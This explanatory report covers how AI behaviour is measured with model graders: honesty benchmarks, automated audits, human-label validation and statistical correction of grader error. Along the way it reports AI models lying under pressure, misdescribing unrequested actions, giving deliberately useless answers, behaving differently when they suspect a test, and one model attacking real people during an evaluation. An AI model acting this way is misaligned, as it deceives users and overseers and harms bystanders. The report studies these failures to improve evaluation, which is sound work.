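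Ren and colleagues also checked MASK's labels against the model's own account. After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, they removed the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role, and asked about its earlier statement. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had labeled clearly honest or clearly lying.

Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. The models were deliberately put under pressure, so these rates don't measure how often they lie in everyday answers.

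The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie, so a model that evades every question scores 100%, just as "No comment" does on TruthfulQA. A model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and Ren and colleagues found that smaller models are less often consistent. If a small model had consistent beliefs on 50% of the propositions and a large model on 90%, and each lied in 40% of those cases, their honesty scores would be 80% and 64%. Comparisons between models of different sizes should therefore also include lies as a share of the examples with a consistent belief, which is 40% for both models here.

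MASK covers only false statements, not misleading omissions. It also depends on the model answering the neutral questions sincerely. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would appear mistaken rather than dishonest.

### Automated audits of long conversations

MASK needs a proposition with a known answer, but a model can also deceive someone about its own actions or plans over a long conversation. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test for this and other behaviour. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Afterwards, a grader scores the transcript on qualities such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests.

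In the first published run, which covered 14 models and 111 scenarios, average scores for deceiving the user were low. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at about 0.07, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.01. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and recommended reading the transcripts as well as the scores.

A transcript sometimes contains the evidence of a lie. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a pattern in which Grok 4 took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the user asked. A grader can catch this by comparing the record of the actions with the later account, much as MASK compares two answers. The grader has no such record when a model misstates its reasons or what it knows.

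The 2.0 version used two auditors and three graders, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which should dilute any self-preference. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A score of 0.05 means little by itself, because it depends on how many scenarios give a model a chance to deceive.

#### How well the graders agree with people

For a figure on agreement, we have to turn to Bloom, a related tool that Anthropic released in December 2025. Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. One model uses a description of the behaviour to write scenarios that might bring it out (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025). A second stage runs the scenarios on the tested model, and a grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

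Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 graders against those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with the labels most consistently on very low and very high scores, which matter most for a measure based on a cut-off.

That is strong agreement for a task this open-ended, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, and the figure is somewhat too high because it comes from the best of 11 graders. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the grading prompt by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three transcripts each, which is too few to show how well the grader detects any one behaviour, including deception.

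They also tested the whole procedure on models with known faults. They used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd habits, hid those prompts from the grader, and checked whether Bloom scored the altered models higher than the originals. It did for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, and when they read the transcripts, they found the original model promoted itself just as much.

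A grader can score only the behavior that the auditor elicits. One of the odd habits was growing steadily more peppy during a conversation. The altered and original models differed by about one point out of ten when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points when other models did. The grader was the same each time, so it could have scored every transcript correctly while the audit as a whole missed the habit.

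Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but these assessments have missed serious problems. In a 2026 report on cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. This suggests that the earlier audits lacked the right scenarios, which better grading would not have fixed.

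### Answers that only sound harmful

Chatbots of the BLEU era sometimes gave false answers, but their developers had no reason to suspect them of doing so strategically. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLM* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that some recent models do something close to this. Instead of refusing a harmful request, these models gave an answer that sounded harmful but was subtly wrong or otherwise useless.

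Such answers fooled every output-based monitor that Panfilov and colleagues used to detect jailbreaks. The text appears to comply, and finding the flaw may require expert knowledge or an experiment. Krumdick and colleagues found the same weakness in graders given questions they could not answer, though in the jailbreak case the tested model produces the error itself.

These false positives make the model look more dangerous on a safety score than it is, whereas one might expect deception to make it look safer. Panfilov and colleagues note that such false answers can act as a trap for malicious users. But the model is still deceiving the person it is talking to, which a harm score does not show.

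The behaviour varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, and the researchers found no clear cause. More capable models were better at it. A developer therefore can't assume that a harm grader validated on one model will work equally well on its successor.

Panfilov and colleagues did find a signal outside the text, in the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. These probes reliably detected the deliberately false answers, and the researchers tested the probes on datasets with verifiable answers. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have.

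### When the model recognises a test

So far, this report has considered whether a grade describes the transcript correctly. A developer also wants the transcript to represent how the model behaves in ordinary use, which is doubtful if the model can detect that it is being tested. Dialogue researchers did not face this problem because BLEU-era chatbots could not recognize an evaluation.

Anthropic has estimated how often suspicion of a test influenced the choices of the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity during audits, and a grader scored each transcript from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more meant that a belief about being tested appeared to be connected to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude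 Opus 5.5.

A grader that reads only text can miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the model's suspicion rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, which are among the most important to test.

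#### A correct grade of unrepresentative behaviour

Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation conversations, the deception rate in the evaluation will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, the rate in ordinary use will be about 9.6%. Even a grader that made no mistakes would report 1.9%, so the developer would underestimate the rate in ordinary use by a factor of about five. Adding test conversations or human labels would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.6%.

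Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. A model that deceived users 10% of the time whether or not it recognised a test would also score 10% in the evaluation. This is called evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. Cheema complains that Anthropic published how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but little or nothing about how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

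One way to check whether test awareness affects behaviour is to make tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a program that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the models tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. This raised a measure of how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

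These results give some reassurance that awareness was not hiding much misbehaviour in those models, but they are not conclusive, because the models could still recognise many of the improved tests. Making a test more realistic can also change it in other ways. Some models showed less unprompted initiative in the revised Petri scenarios, and after reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers thought this was probably because the models had missed opportunities that were now harder to notice.

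Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

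Asking the model directly revealed a conflict that had not been visible in its written reasoning, much as MASK's neutral questions do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test, because the transcript can't show what it would have done without that suspicion.

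## 2024 to 2026: how to validate and correct a model grader

Human labels can expose most of the grading errors described so far, including false alarms, a bias towards markdown and lower accuracy on unfamiliar models, but they can't show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Researchers have also worked out how to use a few hundred labels to correct a failure rate that a grader measured over thousands of outputs. How well this works depends mainly on which outputs people label and whether the grader makes the same mistakes on every model.

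### What 100 labelled outputs can show

Most published checks of model graders are small, and they usually use outputs from the systems under evaluation. Li and colleagues used two graders to score more than 600,000 responses, from 15 models on 41,000 prompts each, and compared the graders with human judgments on 80 samples. The in-car study's check used 37 conversations, Bloom's used 40 transcripts, and MASK's used 150 examples.

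Some studies include little or no human checking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore between one model and another. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what information a grader needs, reports that no human audited any scoring decision.

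A sample of 100 outputs is enough to rule out a useless grader. If a grader agrees with people on 90 of them, its true agreement rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The sample gives much less information about particular kinds of error. If only 15 of the outputs are unsafe and the grader catches 12, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

A small sample can also hide an error that affects one model. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the safety and helpfulness of 15 models, including GPT-5-mini itself. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade open-ended answers from seven models, including its own. Both papers report checking their graders. But if a validation sample covers 15 models equally, a grader that misjudged all of its own answers would lower overall agreement by less than 7 percentage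 points.

The sample also provides no evidence about models released later or about outputs produced under attack, for which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found accuracy close to chance. *Reliability without Validity* notes that researchers usually report exact-match agreement, which, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for chance.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

An agreement figure alone doesn't show whether a grader agrees with people well enough to replace them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a rule for deciding this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Roughly, a grader may replace a human annotator if it matches the other annotators about as well as that person does. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

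Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each label 100 replies safe or unsafe, and the grader labels them too. The test first compares the grader with Ana. For each reply, it checks whether Ana's label or the grader's matches more of Ben's and Carla's labels. Suppose they tie on 80 replies, Ana is closer on 12 and the grader is closer on 8. The grader is then at least as good as Ana on 88% of replies, and Ana is at least as good as the grader on 92%.

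Because people cost more, the test gives the grader an allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The test statistic is:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is Ana's advantage, 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and n is the number of replies. Each reply scores 1 if Ana was closer, −1 if the grader was and 0 for a tie, and the standard deviation of these scores, s, is 0.45. If Ana is an expert, t is −3.6 and the grader clearly wins. If she is a crowdworker, t is −1.3 and the result is not significant. The test repeats this for Ben and Carla, using a stricter threshold to allow for the extra comparisons. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

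Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some kind of prompt. With a basic prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of items and two experts agreed with each other on 66%. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, so the failure may partly reflect a lack of data.

A useless grader can also pass the test. Suppose the three people agree on every reply and find 5 of the 100 unsafe. A grader that labels everything "safe" ties with each person on 95 replies and loses on 5. Each person's advantage is 0.05, so the grader passes even with the crowdworker allowance. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified test for unbalanced labels, and most safety evaluations would need it.

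Something similar happened with summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's ratings, against 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet on 62% of items, Mistral's score was at least as close to the other experts' scores as the excluded expert's was. For GPT-4o, the figure was 48%. Neither model passed, but Mistral did better on this measure, which is the wrong order for anyone who wants to tell good summaries from bad. One possible reason is that a grader can stay close to people's ratings by giving nearly every summary a typical score.

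*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version from an overlapping team, avoids the problem with unbalanced labels. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The grader passes if the results show that it increases disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by less than 10%. In the example above, the grader that always answers "safe" would lower alpha from 1 to 0.48, so it would fail. The test also works when different people label different items, as is usual with crowdworkers.

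Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets. Graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used the best of five prompting methods. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying five methods on the same data gives a grader more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision.

### Altered answers, repeated runs and second graders

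Other checks need few human labels or none. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a program that automates the kind of test that had exposed ADEM's flaws. It uses a language model to alter existing answers in ways that either should or should not change the grade, then counts how often the grader gives the expected result. People can review the altered answers before grading.

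The researchers, from the research organisation RAND, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the share of expected grades, averaged over the four models. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, and PERSUADE consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
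| None (repeated copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indentation | 73% to 83% | 50% to 62% | 35% to 53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer, same content | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite label | 50% | 63% | – |

No grader was reliable on every benchmark. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally did more harm than paraphrasing. This is true of HarmBench and PERSUADE but not FORTRESS. On PERSUADE, graders also did badly on unaltered copies, so layout can't be the main problem there. The researchers selected only ten original answers from each of these benchmarks, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

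The program can also edit records of AI agents at work. It inserted violations into 16 records from AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations, and the other three graders missed two each. Gemini wrongly flagged four of 16 records that the program had edited to comply with the rules, and the others wrongly flagged one each. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with inserted violations, largely because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. This type of test therefore needs more human work for agents than for short answers.

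Google published advice on model graders in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it recommends grading the same output several times to see whether the score changes, and comparing the grader with experts using a statistic that corrects for chance. It also recommends using a separate grader for each criterion and at least two different models, because disagreement between the models can reveal a problem without immediate human review.

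The comparison with experts is the most important of these steps, because the others mainly measure consistency. A grader that always prefers markdown will be stable. Two models can also make the same mistake, as the safety graders did when they agreed almost unanimously on judgments that were mostly wrong.

In measurement theory, a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews widely cited work on model graders and argues that enthusiasm for them has outpaced scrutiny of their reliability and validity.

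### Correcting a failure rate for known errors

A grader with known error rates can still give a useful estimate. Suppose it flags 90% of real failures, which is called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 20% of good outputs. The share of outputs it flags is:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

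If a grader flags 90% of failures and 20% of acceptable outputs, and it flags 30% of a model's outputs overall, the model's true failure rate is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 14%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that grader errors raise the observed rate when the true rate is low and lower it when the true rate is high. For the grader in this example, the observed and true failure rates are equal at 67%. Most models fail far less often than that, so uncorrected grades would make them look worse than they are.

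A developer can also adjust the pass threshold instead of the measured failure rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the developer will accept a true failure rate of up to 5%, this grader should flag at most 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 23.5%, of outputs. Such corrections are still uncommon. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the grader's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts.

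The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how accurately the grader's error rates were estimated. If the false positive rate of 20% comes from 100 good outputs that people labelled, the true value could be from about 12% to 28%. The corrected failure rate would then range from 23% down to 3%. A developer who reports "14%" without that range claims much more precision than the labels support.

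### How shared error rates can reverse a ranking

Comparing two models is harder, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. In this example, the grader catches 90% of failures from each model but raises more false alarms on Model B, perhaps because of B's writing style.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 20% | 10% |
| Grader's false positive rate | 5% | 20% |
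| Share of outputs flagged | 22% | 27% |
| Corrected with the average false positive rate (12.5%) | 12% | 19% |
| Corrected with each model's own rate | 20% | 10% |

Model B fails half as often as Model A, but the grader flags it more often. Correcting both models with the average false positive rate leaves them in the wrong order and widens the gap between them from 5 points to 6.5. Only correcting each model with its own error rates restores the right order. BLEU had the same problem with the human-edited translation of 2005, and grading more outputs wouldn't solve it.

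*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting a grader's results made them less accurate. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw grades put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Correcting the grades with error rates shared by both models increased Qwen's lead to 33 points. Both the raw and corrected results looked statistically secure.

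The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. It passed Gemma's correct answers only 9 percentage points more often than its incorrect ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the 95% interval then ran from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. The formula divides by the gap between the pass rates for correct and incorrect answers, so when that gap is close to zero, it magnifies small errors in the estimates.

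### Ten thousand grades and 200 human labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels on a random sample and uses the grades to adjust for luck in which outputs people happened to label:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose a grader labels 10,000 outputs and people label 200 of them. People find failures in 15% of the 200. The grader flags 31% of the 200 but 30% of the full 10,000, so the sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimated failure rate for the full set is 15% plus 30% minus 31%, or 14%.

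A newer version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, the best λ here is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 14.6%, plus or minus about 4.1 points. The margin of error would be 4.8 points with the human labels alone. With λ = 1 it would be 5.6 points, because the grader's mistakes would add more noise than its labels remove.

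This method doesn't require the grader to make the same errors on every model, but each model needs its own labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. It did better on mathematics, where the two models were almost level. The raw grades put Qwen 4.6 points ahead, and PPI++ reduced this to 0.9, with an interval that included zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are poor.

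#### How much labelling a grader can save

In the example, the 10,000 grades improve precision about as much as 75 extra human labels would. More grades would hardly help, because even with unlimited grades, the share of human labels saved is only the square of the correlation between the grader's labels and people's. Here the correlation is 0.53, so the saving is 28%. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.31 with people's judgments of single answers in Chaganty and colleagues' data, so it would save about 10%.

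The same formula helps explain the 50% limit from *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, which applies to a grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and 90% of the grader's verdicts are right. The saving is largest if every grader error is a false alarm. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader then flags all 100 wrong ones and 100 correct ones, which gives a correlation of 0.67 and a saving of 44%. If half of the errors were missed failures instead, the saving would fall to 20%. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

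The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is easier than producing it, for example because the grader has a good reference answer. If 99% of the grader's verdicts were right, with misses and false alarms equally common, it could reduce the number of labels needed by 89%.

### Rare failures in a school product

Developers also use graders to find individual failures for people to fix. Here precision matters more than an accurate overall rate, and precision falls sharply when failures are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, its graders recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures.

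The team revised 21 graders, each looking for one fault, such as excessive praise or a factual error. They chose the best model for each grader and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear, serious problems counted. For most graders, an output also had to fail several runs in a row, up to five, before it reached the main review queue. The table compares the graders on 2,482 invented test cases.

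| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Analysts could now expect about half of the flags to be real failures. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the team adjusted the graders on the same 2,482 cases, and because it audited the old flags partly with fixed rules but checked all the new ones by hand. The stricter graders also found more real failures than the old ones, which may mean that the fixed rules had wrongly dismissed some.

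Requiring repeated failures also means missing some real ones. If a good output has a 20% chance of failing each run, and the runs are independent, it has only a 0.03% chance of failing all five. But a real failure that the grader catches 90% of the time would reach the queue only 59% of the time. Repetition also doesn't help if the grader wrongly fails a good output on every run.

To check that the revised graders still flagged serious problems, the team wrote 570 cases with obvious violations, and the graders caught all of them. This is weak evidence about how they handle moderate failures, because the team left out borderline cases. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable for an offline review queue but not for a system that moderates live conversations.

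A change to the model behind a grader is a good reason to repeat validation. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not changed.

### When people disagree about the right label

All the corrections above treat human labels as the truth. In the datasets Calderon and colleagues collected, two people gave the same label 86% of the time when judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but only 69% of the time when judging a chatbot's emotional support for queer teenagers. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgment for a grader to reproduce.

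*EuroExec* (2026), which uses experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, warns that a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Once the original experts were no longer available, adding newer models would mean repeating the whole study.

Some disagreement arises because more than one label is defensible. Suppose a test contains 50 clear replies and 50 that could reasonably be labeled either "safe" or "unsafe", but raters must choose one label for each. Grader X gets 45 of the clear replies right and matches the raters' choice on 45 of the ambiguous ones. Grader Y gets all 50 clear replies right but matches the raters on only 25 of the ambiguous ones. X therefore agrees with the raters on 90% of the replies and Y on 75%, but if either label counts as correct on the ambiguous replies, X scores 95% and Y scores 100%.

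*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that this problem affects which grader a developer chooses. The grader selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. A developer can reduce the problem by asking raters to mark every label they would accept.

Omar and colleagues' test compares a grader with a typical member of the whole annotator pool, so a grader can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the annotators. This is a problem when groups hold different views and each considers only its own label correct. If the grader is supposed to reflect each group's judgment, Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately for each group.
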